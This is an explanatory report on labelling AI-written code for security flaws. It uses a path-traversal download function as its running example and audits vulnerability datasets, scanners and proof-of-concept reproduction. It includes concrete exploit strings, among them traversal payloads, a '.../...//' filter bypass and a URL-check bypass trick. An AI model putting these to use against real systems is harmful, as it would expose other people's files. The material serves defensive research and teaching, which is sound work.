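# Supervising AI-written software for hidden security flaws when labels are costly

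## Security flaws in code and what a label records

A vulnerability, or security flaw, is a defect that lets someone make software do what its owner meant to forbid, such as handing over another customer's files. Users notice most defects because something stops working, but a vulnerability can go unnoticed for years because people who use the program as intended never run into it. AI systems write vulnerabilities too, and they write code faster than people can read it. Before February 2025, Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that the company merged into its codebase. As of May 2026, it wrote more than 80%, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. By November, Europa Press' *Claude ya escribe el 90 % del código de Anthropic* (2026) put the share at 90%.

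Anyone who supervises such a system needs examples of code with labels, which are recorded judgements that the code is vulnerable or secure. Security labels are expensive to make and often wrong, largely because of what a vulnerability is.

### A path check that is one character short

Suppose a web service lets customers download files from the folder `/srv/files` by sending a file name. The function below joins the name to the folder's path, resolves the result into a full path, and rejects any path that does not begin with `/srv/files`.

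```python
def download(requested):
    path = os.path.abspath(os.path.join("/srv/files", requested))
    if not path.startswith("/srv/files"):
        raise PermissionError
    return open(path, "rb").read()
```

The function resolves the path first because `..` means "go up one folder". A request for `../../etc/passwd` resolves to `/etc/passwd`, which does not begin with `/srv/files`, so the function rejects it. But suppose the server also has a sibling folder called `/srv/files-private`. A request for `../files-private/payroll.csv` resolves to `/srv/files-private/payroll.csv`, which does begin with `/srv/files`, so the check passes and the customer gets the payroll. Comparing against `/srv/files/`, with the trailing slash, fixes this because the folder's name must then end after `files`.

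Ordinary tests give the same results for both versions. Both return the report when a test requests `report.pdf`, and both refuse a more adversarial request for `/etc/passwd`. Only someone already thinking of the sibling folder would write a test that distinguishes them. The first version is subtly insecure code, meaning code that works, passes its tests and looks sound but contains a vulnerability.

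Programmers do make this mistake. PyMdown Extensions is a set of add-ons for a Python library that turns Markdown text into web pages. One of its features lets a document include text from other files, within a folder that the site's owner chooses. According to OSV's *PYSEC-2026-2999* (2026), an entry in a database of flaws in open-source software, the project fixed a path flaw in that feature in 2023, but the fix also blocked legitimate files in nested folders. In May 2023 a further change relaxed the check by comparing string prefixes instead of directories. Every release for about the next three years let a document confined to `docs` read files from `docs_secret`. The project's 737 tests did not detect the flaw. The suggested repair adds the separator and a 738th test, which fails on the old code and passes on the new.

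### Names for flaws and scores for detectors

A CWE is an entry in a public catalogue of software weakness types, which the American non-profit MITRE maintains. A CVE is an entry in a public catalogue of individual disclosed vulnerabilities. The download function's flaw belongs to CWE-22, path traversal, but has no CVE because the function is invented. The PyMdown flaw has one, and INCIBE's *CVE-2026-46338* (2026), a record kept by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the flaw under CWE-22 with a severity of 4.3 out of 10. CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration*, a listing from Luxembourg's computer incident centre, lists 13,237 vulnerabilities under CWE-22 alone.

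A proof of concept is an input or program that triggers a vulnerability, proving it is real. For the download function, the request `../files-private/payroll.csv` is enough. OSV's entry for PyMdown includes a short script that creates a `docs` folder and a `docs_secret` folder, puts a file in the second, and prints that file's contents from a document that should only have access to the first.

A static analyser, or scanner, searches code for flaws without running it. GitHub's scanner, CodeQL, has a rule for exactly this mistake in Java programs. GitHub's *Partial path traversal vulnerability* documents the rule, files the mistake under CWE-23, a neighbouring category, and gives it a severity of 9.3. So two competent organisations tag and score the same pattern differently. The severities reasonably differ because one describes a particular flaw in one program and the other describes a pattern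 that could appear in any program, but someone who collects tags to train a classifier will not see that reason.

Recall and precision measure how well a scanner, or any other reviewer, does its job. Recall is the share of real flaws that it finds, and precision is the share of its reports that are real. GitHub rates the precision of its path rule as "medium", which makes sense because a program that compares against a path without the separator may be harmless if the path comes from the program's own settings and no outsider can influence it. GitHub also offers a narrower rule that reports only instances with evidence that a remote attacker could exploit them. The narrower rule probably has better precision and worse recall.

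Precision also depends on something outside the detector, the base rate, which is the share of all code under review that is vulnerable. Real vulnerable code is rare. Nong, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis*, surveyed the field's datasets and cite one large collection of functions from real projects with roughly 1 vulnerable function to 33 benign ones. Take 3,400 functions at that rate, 100 of them vulnerable, and a detector with a recall of 90% that wrongly flags 10% of secure functions. It reports 90 real flaws and 330 false ones, for a precision of 21%. Now test the same detector on a tidy set of 100 vulnerable and 100 secure functions. It reports 90 real flaws and 10 false ones, for a precision of 90%. In general, with recall *r*, base rate *b* and a share *f* of secure code wrongly flagged,

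precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)),

and when *b* is small the second term in the denominator swamps the first. A precision figure from a balanced test set therefore says very little about what a reviewer will face at work.

The two versions of the download function form a vulnerable-fixed pair, which is the same code before and after a security fix. Researchers use such pairs to test what a detector responds to. A detector that flags both versions may be responding to file handling in general, or to the word `abspath`. It will still score well on any test set where vulnerable functions tend to handle files and secure ones do not. That shortcut fails on the pair because the two versions differ by a single character and only one is vulnerable.

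### Why "secure" is the harder label

Whether the download function is vulnerable depends on a threat model, a statement of what an attacker can do and what counts as harm. A reasonable one would be that the attacker can send any request but cannot write to the server's disk, and that harm means reading any file outside `/srv/files`. Call the set of requests open to the attacker *A*. The two labels then have different logical forms:

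- vulnerable: there is some request in *A* that causes harm;
- secure: no request in *A* causes harm.

One working attack proves that code is insecure, and anyone who doubts it can run the request again. Testing can't prove that code is secure, however many requests the code refuses, because there is always another request to try and it might get through.

In *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016), Cormac Herley of Microsoft Research argues more generally that observation can show a system to be insecure but can never show an arbitrary system to be secure. A claim of security is about the future, and a period without incident is equally compatible with a sound system and with one whose flaw nobody has found yet. Between May 2023 and the disclosure, anyone who labelled functions without a recorded CVE as secure would have labelled the PyMdown function secure. Most "secure" labels record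 that nobody has found an attack, but they seldom record how hard anyone looked.

A proof can cover every request in *A* at once, which avoids the search for attacks, but it still relies on assumptions about the attacker and the machine. The survey *SoK* (2024), on guarantees in software security, gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel. Researchers formally proved that information in seL4 flows only where its security policy permits. Five years later, Spectre, an attack that exploits the way processors guess which instructions they will need next, violated the proved property. The proof held for the flows it covered, but information could also leak through the processor's hardware. Herley observes more generally that when a proof wrongly assumes an attacker cannot do something, the mistake comes to light only once an attacker does it.

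The repaired download function has a gap of the same kind. Its path check does not follow symbolic links, which are files that point to other files. An attacker who could create a link inside `/srv/files` could point it to the payroll and request the link by name, and the check would pass. OSV's entry notes the same gap in the repaired PyMdown code but treats it as a separate concern because creating a link requires write access, which is much harder to get. That is a sensible decision about the threat model. The same repaired code is secure against someone who can only send requests but vulnerable to someone who can also write to the folder. If a label omits the threat model, the reader can't tell which attacker it assumes.

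A less familiar consequence of Herley's argument is that if nothing can show that a system is secure, nothing can refute a bare claim that it is insecure. If a scanner flags a prefix check and a developer spends an afternoon failing to exploit it, the code may still be vulnerable. A working attack is about as strong as evidence for a "vulnerable" label gets in this field. A label based only on suspicion can stay in a dataset indefinitely, because no experiment can refute it.

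In practice, people dismiss such reports by assuming particular circumstances. *AI and Secure Code Generation* (Aitel and Geer, 2025) separates hazards from risks. A flaw in the code is a hazard, and it becomes a risk only if an attacker can reach and exploit it. The paper points out that a web server may contain code that looks badly flawed in isolation while its configuration keeps hostile data from reaching that code, and that a tool that marks functions "vulnerable" or "safe" by their resemblance to past exploits cannot express the difference. A hazard can also become a risk without any change to the code. The download function's missing separator is only a hazard on a server with no sibling folder to steal from, but it becomes a risk when an administrator creates `/srv/files-backup`. A team that labels code has to decide whether its labels record hazards or risks. Labelling hazards seems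 safer for code that will run in places its author never sees, though it produces more reports of flaws that no attacker can exploit.

### An evidence ladder

Labels vary widely in the evidence behind them, so it helps to rank that evidence. Nong and colleagues propose an "evidence ladder" that runs from bare assertions that a vulnerability exists to demonstrations of one. They built it from 1,522 papers, 111 of which they read closely, and they illustrate it with a memory error in a C program. The same rungs apply to the download function with little change.

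| Evidence | In the download example | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category tag | "CWE-22" on a record | Someone assigned the flaw to a category | Everything about the code itself; categories also overlap |
| Function label | `download` marked "vulnerable" | Someone asserts that this function is vulnerable | Which statement is at fault, why, whether an attacker can reach it, whether the label is right |
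| Patch | The added separator | A developer with the right to change the code changed these lines to address the flaw | Whether every changed line has to do with security |
| Running proof of concept | A request that returns `payroll.csv` | The attack works in the tested environment | Whether other routes lead to the same flaw |

Most training data is labelled at the function level. To make labelling affordable, dataset builders cut single functions out of larger programs, which removes the code that calls them. Someone who sees only the five lines of `download` cannot know whether `requested` comes from a stranger on the internet or from the program's own configuration. Even a careful labeller therefore cannot determine the correct label for some functions.

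A patch is better evidence because a developer responsible for the code had to act on it, and it shows where they thought the flaw was. But developers often include unrelated changes in the same commit. If the commit that adds the separator also renames a variable in a logging function, a script that labels every function touched by a security fix will mark the logging function as vulnerable. Much of the field's data comes from scripts roughly like this, and audits have found label accuracy below 60% in some widely used collections.

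Written explanations and traces fall outside the ladder. An explanation ("the prefix lacks a separator, so sibling folders match") is more useful to a reader than any tag, but it is still only a claim. Nong and colleagues found that models wrote most of the explanations in the datasets they examined, and when a model writes both the label and the explanation, the explanation is not an independent check. A trace records what a program did when it ran. Producing a useful one requires an input worth running, and a person or a tool must still determine whether the recorded behavior was a violation.

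Stronger evidence generally costs more. A label taken from a patch requires little more than copying the difference between two versions of a file. A proof of concept takes security expertise and a working copy of the whole program, and one benchmark that started from 448 CVEs ended up with 23 usable exploits. The pattern isn't perfectly regular, since a patch is cheaper to obtain than an expert's written explanation. Some narrow questions can also be settled cheaply. Code-writing models sometimes call for software packages that do not exist, which is dangerous because an attacker can then publish a package under the invented name. Researchers have checked 576,000 samples of generated code for such packages by looking up the names in a registry, but no comparable registry exists for vulnerabilities in general.

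A proof of concept is the most expensive kind of label, but it is worth the expense because it is easy to verify, and the person who verifies it does not have to trust the person who made it. This applies only to flaws that have an observable effect when triggered. Weak encryption or a password written into the source code may never cause a visible failure in a test, and Nong and colleagues note that one benchmark of executable tests uses a language model to judge such cases.

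Every rung of the ladder is evidence that code is vulnerable, but there is no similar ladder for showing that code is secure. The closest evidence is a proof of concept that worked before a patch and fails after it, which shows only that one attack no longer works. Suppose a hurried developer repairs the download function by deleting every `../` from incoming requests and leaves the prefix check as it was. The request for `../files-private/payroll.csv` becomes a request for `files-private/payroll.csv`, which stays inside `/srv/files`, so the proof of concept fails. MITRE's guidance on path traversal describes how to bypass this fix with the string `.../...//`, because deleting each `../` from it leaves `../`. A request for `.../...//files-private/payroll.csv` therefore still reaches the payroll file, even though the code passed the before-and-after test.

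### Three uses of labels in supervision

People who supervise a code-writing system use labels to train it, review its code before merging, and measure how often it makes mistakes.

In training, labels determine which code the system learns to write more of. Training needs many labels, and it can't teach the system distinctions that the labels don't record. If the labels come from a scanner with no rule for missing separators, both versions of `download` get the same reward, and training doesn't favor the right one. Passing tests is no substitute for these labels. Nong and colleagues cite an experiment with coding agents, AI systems that modify software directly, in which 4.3% to 6.0% of the patches that worked correctly were vulnerable, even though no attacker was trying to make them so.

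Review before merging requires a quick verdict on a single change from a person or model that has not seen the code before. Because flaws are rare, most reports from the detector in the earlier example are false alarms. A developer has to open 420 reports to find 90 flaws, and 10 more flaws enter the product unreported. A team that tires of false alarms will raise the threshold for reporting and lose some recall. In the past, a person usually reviewed a tool's output before the software was changed. Coding agents increasingly remove that step, so a wrong verdict can lead to a change in the product that nobody has read.

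Measurement means estimating how often the system writes vulnerable code, or how well a detector finds it. This can take far fewer labels than training, provided the labels are trustworthy and the sample resembles the code people will run. If every "vulnerable" label rests on a working attack and every "secure" label means only that nobody found one, the measured rate of flaws is a lower bound, and the true rate may be higher by an unknown amount.

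Researchers currently use the best evidence of security flaws almost entirely to measure models rather than to train them. Nong and colleagues examined 41 datasets of code samples, 25 of which had been used for training. Of the 24 datasets built on executable evidence, such as proofs of concept, they found 17 used as benchmarks and none used for training. So models learn mostly from labels that are asserted rather than demonstrated, even though researchers test them on demonstrated flaws. The labels in the code-sample datasets also don't seem to be getting better. Among the datasets whose labels Nong and colleagues could assess, 3 of the 8 published up to 2023 had independently checked labels, compared with 2 of the 7 from 2026. These numbers are too small to establish a decline.

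## Labels from experts, vulnerability records and scanners

Most security labels come from experts who read code, from public records of past vulnerabilities, or from scanners. All of these are cheaper than building a working attack, but all can be badly wrong, so the price of a label means little without the source's error rate. If each label costs *c* and a share *a* of the labels are correct, each correct label costs *c*/*a*. This is a lower limit because it leaves out the harm that wrong labels do to a model trained on them.

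### Expert labels

Zhou, Siow and colleagues (2019), in *Devign*, built a large dataset of vulnerable and secure functions by labelling commits by hand. A commit is a saved set of changes to a program, with a short message describing them. They gathered commits from four big C projects (the Linux kernel, QEMU, Wireshark and FFmpeg) and kept the 48,687 whose messages contained a security-related keyword. A team of four security researchers then sorted these into commits that fixed a vulnerability and commits that did not. They labelled every function changed by a vulnerability fix as vulnerable, using the version from before the fix, and labelled functions changed by the other commits as secure.

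The work took about 600 hours and produced 58,965 labelled functions. That comes to 44 seconds of expert time per commit, or 37 seconds per function.

In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) randomly sampled 50 functions labelled vulnerable in the published part of Devign. Three of the researchers read the code before and after each commit, the commit message and any CVE record or developer discussion, and then voted. They judged 12 of the 50 functions, or 24%, to be vulnerable. At that accuracy, each correct "vulnerable" label costs 1/0.24, or about 4.2, times the nominal price. Because the sample is small, the true multiple could plausibly be anywhere from about 2.7 to 7.

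Of the 50 wrong labels, 29 were on changes that had nothing to do with security, usually because the whole commit was unrelated to it. One such commit had a message about removing "ad-hoc leak checking code", and another was about instrumenting memory management. The words "leak" and "memory" also appear in descriptions of real vulnerabilities, so someone with 44 seconds per commit could easily assume these commits were related to security.

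At 37 seconds per label and 4.2 labels for each correct one, the original labelling took about two and a half minutes per correct label. But nobody knows which quarter of the labels is correct, and finding out takes far longer than the labelling did. Risse, Liu and Böhme (2024), in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam*, rechecked 300 functions marked vulnerable in three datasets. Two researchers read each function independently, for up to 15 minutes each, and the work took more than 150 hours, or about half an hour of expert time per function. They were more lenient than Ding and colleagues and accepted 47% of the Devign labels, so each confirmed vulnerable function took a little over an hour. At half an hour per function, rechecking all 27,652 functions that Zhou and colleagues marked as vulnerable would take one person about seven working years.

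SVEN, a dataset from He and Vechev's *Large Language Models for Code* (2023), is an example of careful expert labelling at an affordable scale. He and Vechev started from commits that three existing datasets listed as security fixes, read them by hand, and kept only the changes that fixed a vulnerability. One rejected commit only changed a directory name, but its dataset listed it as a path traversal fix because its message contained the words "path" and "fix". They also removed cleanup that developers had mixed in with real fixes, and fixes that made sense only within one project.

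Ding and colleagues found 94% of SVEN's vulnerable labels correct, so the wrong labels add only about 6% to the labeling time per correct label. He and Vechev don't report their hours, so the time per label is unknown. The dataset's coverage is narrow. Its 1,606 functions, in 803 vulnerable-fixed pairs, span nine weakness types (CWEs), chosen partly because each had more than 40 usable fixes. A quarter of the functions concern SQL injection, in which an attacker's input becomes part of a database command, and 114 concern path traversal. SVEN has no examples of the hundreds of other weakness types, so it can't be used for training or testing on them.

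### What reviewers miss

Labelling a security fix is easier than reviewing new code, because the fix's message and changed lines show the labeller where to look. Edmundson, Holtkamp and colleagues (2013) tested the harder task in *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review*, asking developers to find vulnerabilities planted in Anchor CMS, a web application. Their results broadly match those of later studies of real review comments in Chromium and Node.js packages. Developers recognise certain flaws, such as cross-site scripting, where an attacker's script runs in another user's browser, but review finds relatively few security flaws overall.

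Reviewers miss security flaws partly because they are often looking for something else. Braz and Bacchelli (2022) interviewed 10 professional developers and surveyed 182 practitioners, and most did not immediately mention security when they described what they focus on in a review. In an online experiment, 146 participants reviewed code that failed to validate its input properly, then reviewed it again after being told to look for security flaws. This helped, but many participants still missed the flaw unless the code made a familiar kind of attack visible.

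That applies directly to subtly insecure code. The path check in the download function looks like a defence, and nothing near it suggests an attack it fails to stop.

### Mining labels from security fixes

Vulnerability records offer a way to avoid most of the expert reading. Developers have already found these flaws and fixed them, and the fixes sit in public repositories. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023), in *DIVERSEVUL*, describe a typical procedure for turning them into labels:

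1. Collect reports. They examined 29 websites that track security issues and kept the two with the most links to commits.
2. Find the fixes. They extracted the commit links from each report and dropped any link that appeared in a comment containing "introduced" or "first included", since that commit had probably created the flaw. They also checked by hand every commit that changed ten or more functions.
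3. Compare versions. For each remaining commit, they extracted the functions that it changed, along with the unchanged functions in the same files.
4. Assign labels. A changed function is vulnerable in its old version and secure in its new one. An unchanged function is secure.
5. Remove exact duplicates.

The result, DiverseVul, has 18,945 vulnerable and 330,492 secure functions from 7,514 commits. Nobody had to read most of them.

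Step 4 mislabels any function with an unrelated edit in the same commit, like the logging function with the renamed variable, because a commit doesn't record why each line changed. It also mislabels functions that had to change along with the repair. Suppose a developer repairs the `download` function by adding a second argument for the permitted folder. Six other functions call `download` and must now supply that argument. The script labels all seven changed functions vulnerable, although only `download` contained the flaw.

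Knock-on changes like these accounted for 23 of the 35 wrong labels that Risse and colleagues found in their DiverseVul sample. They accounted for 29 of 61 in BigVul, an older dataset that follows links from CVE records to commits. In the same audit, over half of Devign's wrong labels came from an earlier error, the selection of commits that had fixed no vulnerability. One might expect this error in Devign, because it found commits by keyword without consulting vulnerability records.

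Much research depends on BigVul and Devign. Risse and colleagues surveyed 81 papers on machine learning for vulnerability detection, published in leading venues between 2020 and 2024, and each dataset appears in 36 of them. *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets* (Croft, Babar and Kholoosi, 2023) reports an earlier audit than those by Ding and by Risse. All three teams checked only functions marked vulnerable. The table gives the share of those labels that each team accepted.

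| Dataset | How its labels were made | Ding and colleagues | Risse and colleagues | Croft and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVEN | Experts filtered mined fixes | 94% | – | – |
| PrimeVul, description rule | Script | 92% | – | – |
| PrimeVul, one-function rule | Script | 86% | – | – |
| DiverseVul | Script | 60% | 65% | – |
| CVEfixes | Script | 51.7% | – | – |
| CrossVul | Script | 47.8% | – | – |
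| VulnPatchPairs | Pairs taken from Devign | 36% | – | – |
| BigVul | Script | 25% | 39% | 54.3% |
| Devign | Experts judged commits, script marked functions | 24% | 47% | 80% |

Ding and colleagues took their figures for DiverseVul, CVEfixes, CrossVul and BigVul from Chen and colleagues. The published percentages for BigVul are consistent with a sample of only 32 functions, so the difference between 25% and 39% could be due to chance. The differences for Devign are too large to be due to chance.

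### Two stricter rules

Ding and colleagues built the PrimeVul dataset in response. They merged the commits behind BigVul, CrossVul, CVEfixes and DiverseVul, left out Devign because many of its commits were unrelated to security, and replaced step 4 with two narrower rules. Under the one-function rule, a function counts as vulnerable if it is the only function the security fix changed. The description rule uses the National Vulnerability Database, a US government database in which analysts add descriptions to CVE entries. Under this rule, a function counts as vulnerable if the description names it, or if the description names its file and the fix changed nothing else in that file.

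In the example with six callers, the one-function rule rejects all seven functions. The description rule can still recover `download` if the analyst mentioned it by name. A script using these rules comes close to the accuracy of SVEN's hand-checked labels and covers 140 weakness types instead of nine.

The rules achieve this by discarding a lot of data. PrimeVul has 6,968 vulnerable functions. DiverseVul alone should contain around 11,000 correctly labelled ones, if 60% of its vulnerable labels are right, so many correct labels must have been removed along with the wrong ones. Some of the loss comes from stricter removal of duplicates, but the one-function rule favours flaws that a developer can fix in one place. Flaws whose repair touches several functions will be scarcer in PrimeVul than in real software, so a detector's score on PrimeVul will be weaker evidence of how well it finds them.

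PrimeVul also gave a much lower estimate of how well the detectors of 2024 worked. Researchers usually summarised a detector by its F1 score, which combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). StarCoder2, a code model with 7 billion parameters, scored 68.26% when Ding and colleagues trained and tested it on BigVul. The BigVul-trained model scored only 3.09% on PrimeVul, and training it on PrimeVul instead raised the score to 18.05%.

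Label error explains only part of that fall. Of the vulnerable functions in BigVul's test set, 12.7% also appear word for word in its training set, whereas PrimeVul contains no such copies and tests only on commits later than those in the training data. PrimeVul's test set also has a lower base rate, with 2.7% of its functions vulnerable against roughly 6% in BigVul, which alone lowers precision. StarCoder2 is far behind current models, so its 3% doesn't indicate how well they would do. Its results still show that a model could score 68% on BigVul without being much use on other code.

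Risse and colleagues found a likely explanation for some of those high scores. They trained a simple classifier using only how often each word appeared in a function, ignoring word order and code structure. On BigVul it reached an F1 score of 86%, ten points below the best published detector. On DiverseVul the same method scored only 11%, compared with 48% for the best detector. Word counts alone are therefore enough to get a very good score on BigVul, though these results don't prove that published detectors relied on them.

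### Why one audit put Devign at 80%

Croft and colleagues asked an easier question than the other auditors did. They checked whether the changed lines in a function were relevant to the vulnerability that the commit or report described, and they say they did not check whether anyone could exploit the vulnerability. When they found a case ambiguous, they provisionally counted the label as correct.

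Ding and colleagues accepted a "vulnerable" label only if the function was a security risk by itself. In one FFmpeg fix, the function `wma_decode_init` calls another function, `init_vlc`, which contains the flaw. Croft and colleagues would accept the label on both functions, while Ding and colleagues accept it only on `init_vlc`. Ding and colleagues also rejected flaws spread across several functions, such as race conditions, which depend on the order in which parts of a program run. These multi-function flaws made up 18% of the Devign sample. Adding them back would raise the 24% to 42%, close to the 47% that Risse and colleagues found.

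The rest of the gap to 80% is harder to explain, since Ding and colleagues considered 58% of the sample irrelevant to security. A plausible reason is that Devign has no CVE records. For BigVul, Croft and colleagues could compare each change with an official description of the vulnerability. For Devign they had little besides the commit message, and a function changed in a commit about memory handling is relevant to that message whether or not the commit fixed a vulnerability. Risse and colleagues suggest instead that the 80% includes functions labelled secure, whose labels are more often right, but Croft and colleagues say they examined only functions labelled vulnerable.

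A correct Devign label therefore costs 1.25, 2.1 or 4.2 times the nominal price, depending on how "correct" is defined. The loosest definition may be good enough for listing places where security work has happened, but it is a poor basis for training a code-writing system, because the training labels must identify which function contained the mistake.

None of the audits gives an error rate for the "secure" labels. In BigVul, Croft and colleagues found identical functions with opposite labels. This happened because a function was labelled "secure" when a commit left it untouched, but was later found to contain a vulnerability. They cite their own earlier work on another dataset, which found at least twice as many of these undiscovered vulnerabilities as known ones.

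### Functions that nobody can judge alone

Of the 81 papers surveyed by Risse and colleagues, 88% treat vulnerability detection as judging a single function without the rest of the program. The researchers examined 151 functions that their audit had confirmed as vulnerable and found that a reader could not establish the vulnerability of any of them from the function's own code alone.

In one example from TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, a function crashes if its `num_splits` argument is zero, and only its callers determine whether that can happen. In each dataset, 40% to 47% of the cases depended on the function's arguments, and a slightly larger share depended on what another function returns.

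The researchers then did the reverse with 90 functions labelled secure, trying to invent a reasonable surrounding program that would make each one vulnerable. They succeeded with 82.

The 82 functions in the second result may still be secure in the programs they came from, and the researchers don't claim otherwise. C leaves most checking to the programmer, and many harmless C functions will crash if a caller passes them an invalid pointer. Nong and colleagues cite a milder estimate of the problem. In a large benchmark built from security patches, about one CVE in six has a label that nobody can reliably recover from the code supplied with it. The two figures measure different things, since the first concerns isolated functions and the second concerns whatever code a benchmark includes.

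Labellers can often recover the missing code, because Devign, BigVul and DiverseVul all record which commit each function came from. They can restore the whole program at that commit and read the function's callers. This slows labelling, and is partly why Risse and colleagues needed half an hour per function when Zhou and colleagues had spent under a minute.

### Scanner labels

Running a scanner on one more function costs almost nothing, so scanners have produced the largest datasets. For D2A, researchers ran the scanner Infer on six open-source projects, before and after each commit that looked like a bug fix. They labelled the flagged code vulnerable if the warning disappeared after the commit and secure if the warning stayed. This gave them about 1.3 million labelled functions.

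Croft and colleagues checked 70 of D2A's vulnerable labels and accepted only 20, even under a lenient standard. Over 97% of the warnings belonged to the class that the scanner marks as least reliable, and many of the supposed fixes were ordinary commits that mentioned a word like "memory". The dataset is also smaller than it looks, since each distinct function appears dozens of times on average. When the researchers trained a detector on D2A and scored it against their corrected labels, its precision dropped by 80%.

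Researchers now judge AI-written code mainly with scanners. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) lists nine papers on secure code generation from leading software engineering venues in 2025. Eight used a scanner to score the generated code, and four of those eight included no human check of the results.

To find out how far those verdicts can be trusted, Firouzi and Ghafari used 1,080 Python samples written by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, ten for each of 108 tasks. The model had criticised and revised its own code before submitting it. Each task targeted one CWE. The reviewers, a doctoral student and a master's student supervised by a faculty expert, recorded only whether the sample contained that weakness. One reviewer read all 1,080 samples, and the other read 108 as a check.

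The two students' labels were unusually consistent. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. The students reached 0.94, while Risse's two researchers reached 0.64 when judging whether functions were vulnerable, and Croft's reached 0.63. The samples in the newer study were probably easier to read than functions cut from the Linux kernel, and the question was much narrower. It is easier to judge reliably whether code allows path traversal than whether it is secure, but the narrower judgment doesn't cover other weaknesses.

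Semgrep, an open-source scanner, matched the hand label on only 65% of the samples, even though the overall rates were nearly equal. Reviewers labeled 61% of the samples secure by hand, and Semgrep passed 60%. The rates were close because Semgrep passed some insecure samples and flagged a similar number of secure ones.

Take 100 samples, of which 39 are vulnerable. Semgrep flags 40. If it misses *m* vulnerable samples and wrongly flags *f* secure ones, then 39 − *m* + *f* = 40, so *f* is one more than *m*. It disagrees with the hand labels on 35 samples, so *m* + *f* = 35. That gives 17 missed flaws and 18 false alarms:

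| | Vulnerable by hand | Secure by hand | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semgrep flags it | 22 | 18 | 40 |
| Semgrep passes it | 17 | 43 | 60 |
| Total | 39 | 61 | 100 |

Semgrep gives 35 samples the wrong label, but the two kinds of mistake nearly cancel, so its overall rate is off by only *f* − *m*, or one sample. The mistakes may not cancel on other code, so the closeness of Semgrep's 60% to the true rate may be little more than a coincidence. Correcting a measured rate for such errors requires some trustworthy labels from the same code.

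Semgrep's 65% agreement with the hand labels is also weaker than it appears, because a rule that called every sample secure would match 61%. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement expected by chance, is about 0.27.

CodeQL missed vulnerable samples more often than it flagged safe ones. It passed 80% of the samples, so anyone who relied on it would have thought the code much more secure than it was. It found 34% of the vulnerable samples (recall), and 67% of the samples it flagged were vulnerable (precision). Semgrep's recall was 54% and its precision was 52%. Firouzi and Ghafari report that CodeQL matched the hand labels on 61% of samples, but that figure doesn't fit their other numbers. The recall and precision imply about 68% for CodeQL and 63% for Semgrep, which would put CodeQL ahead of Semgrep instead of behind it. Either way, both scanners' agreement with the hand labels was far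 below the human reviewers' agreement with each other.

A scanner's "secure" verdict adds little information. Overall, 61% of these samples are secure, compared with about 72% of those that Semgrep passes and about 68% of those that CodeQL passes. One sample that neither tool flagged was meant to send users only to pages on `example.com`. It checked the address with a pattern, much as the download function checks its path, and an attacker could probably get past the check by writing `example.com` before an @ sign and the real destination after it.

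The study's numbers come only from short Python tasks and one older model. The reviewers looked for a single CWE in each sample, so some of the "secure" samples may contain other vulnerabilities. Nobody checked the scanners' warnings about those other weaknesses.

Requiring both scanners to agree raises the precision of "vulnerable" labels to 76%, so a correct label costs about 1.3 times the nominal price, which is close to zero. But the two scanners agree on only 30% of the vulnerable samples, and the flaws this requirement excludes are likely to be the hardest to recognise from a pattern in the code.

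## Labels from working attacks and formal proofs

Commit scripts and scanners label code without running it, which keeps the labels cheap but causes many of their errors. Running the code and making it do something forbidden gives much stronger evidence of a flaw, and others can repeat the attack. For known flaws, building such an attack used to take an expert hours, and AI agents can now do it for a few dollars. Attacks still produce only "vulnerable" labels, because a failed attack proves little. A comparably strong "secure" label requires a mathematical proof, which covers only the property that was formally specified.

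### Turning an attack into a label

A labeller who has a proof of concept and a security fix can turn them into a label in four steps:

1. Build the vulnerable version. This means fetching the code as it stood just before the fix, installing the libraries it needs and starting it.
2. Run the proof of concept.
3. Confirm the effect with a separate check. For the download function, the check could put a random string in a file in the sibling folder and see whether the string comes back.
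4. Run the same attack on the fixed version, where it should fail.

The last step checks that the attack exploits the flaw named in the label by running it on the software with and without the fix. If the attack works on both versions, either the fix is incomplete or the attack exploits something else. *VulnRepairEval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) runs each attack in two isolated copies of the software that differ only in the patch, so any difference in the result must come from the patch.

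Every step can go wrong. *From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (Ullah, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) introduces CVE-Genie, a team of AI agents that carries out the first three steps, starting from a CVE entry. When the agents could not install the real program, they sometimes wrote and used a simplified imitation. They also sometimes installed the latest version of a package, in which the developers had already fixed the flaw.

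The check in step 3 is just as easy to get wrong. One CVE involved a Python library that crashes with a "RecursionError" on deeply nested input. The agents' first checking script accepted any failed run whose output contained that word, even though a program can print it without triggering the flaw. A second agent criticised the script, and the revised version confirmed that the installed library was vulnerable and that the error came from the library's own code. In a test on 15 CVEs that the full system could reproduce, removing this kind of criticism cut successes to 8 and raised false reproductions by 47%.

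Published benchmarks contain similar mistakes. *ExploreRepair* (2026) tested a repair system on 40 flaws in C and C++ programs, but had to drop 5 because their attack tests already passed on the vulnerable version and so couldn't distinguish it from the fixed one. *Vul4Py* (2026), a benchmark of Python flaws, keeps only reports that mention a proof of concept and link to exactly one fix commit. This rule gives clean pairs of vulnerable and fixed code, but it excludes flaws that took several commits to repair.

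A fixed version that withstands the original attack may still be open to others, so that result alone doesn't justify labeling it "secure". *P2Patch* (2026) describes a repair system that attacks the program again after each patch, looking for other ways to reach the same flaw. Every attack that works becomes a test that later patches must pass. A search like this could catch the hurried repair of the download function that deletes `../` from requests. It still doesn't prove the code secure, but the label can at least record how thorough the search was.

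### The price of reproducing a known flaw

Before AI agents, skilled people needed many hours to reproduce a flaw. Ullah and colleagues cite work by Mu and colleagues in which 43 analysts spent more than 3,600 hours on 368 memory flaws in Linux. Later papers disagree about how many the analysts reproduced. Ullah and colleagues imply that the analysts reproduced all 368, which would be about 10 hours each. Nguyen, Levillain and colleagues (2026), in *NICE*, give a success rate of 54.9%, or about 18 hours per working attack.

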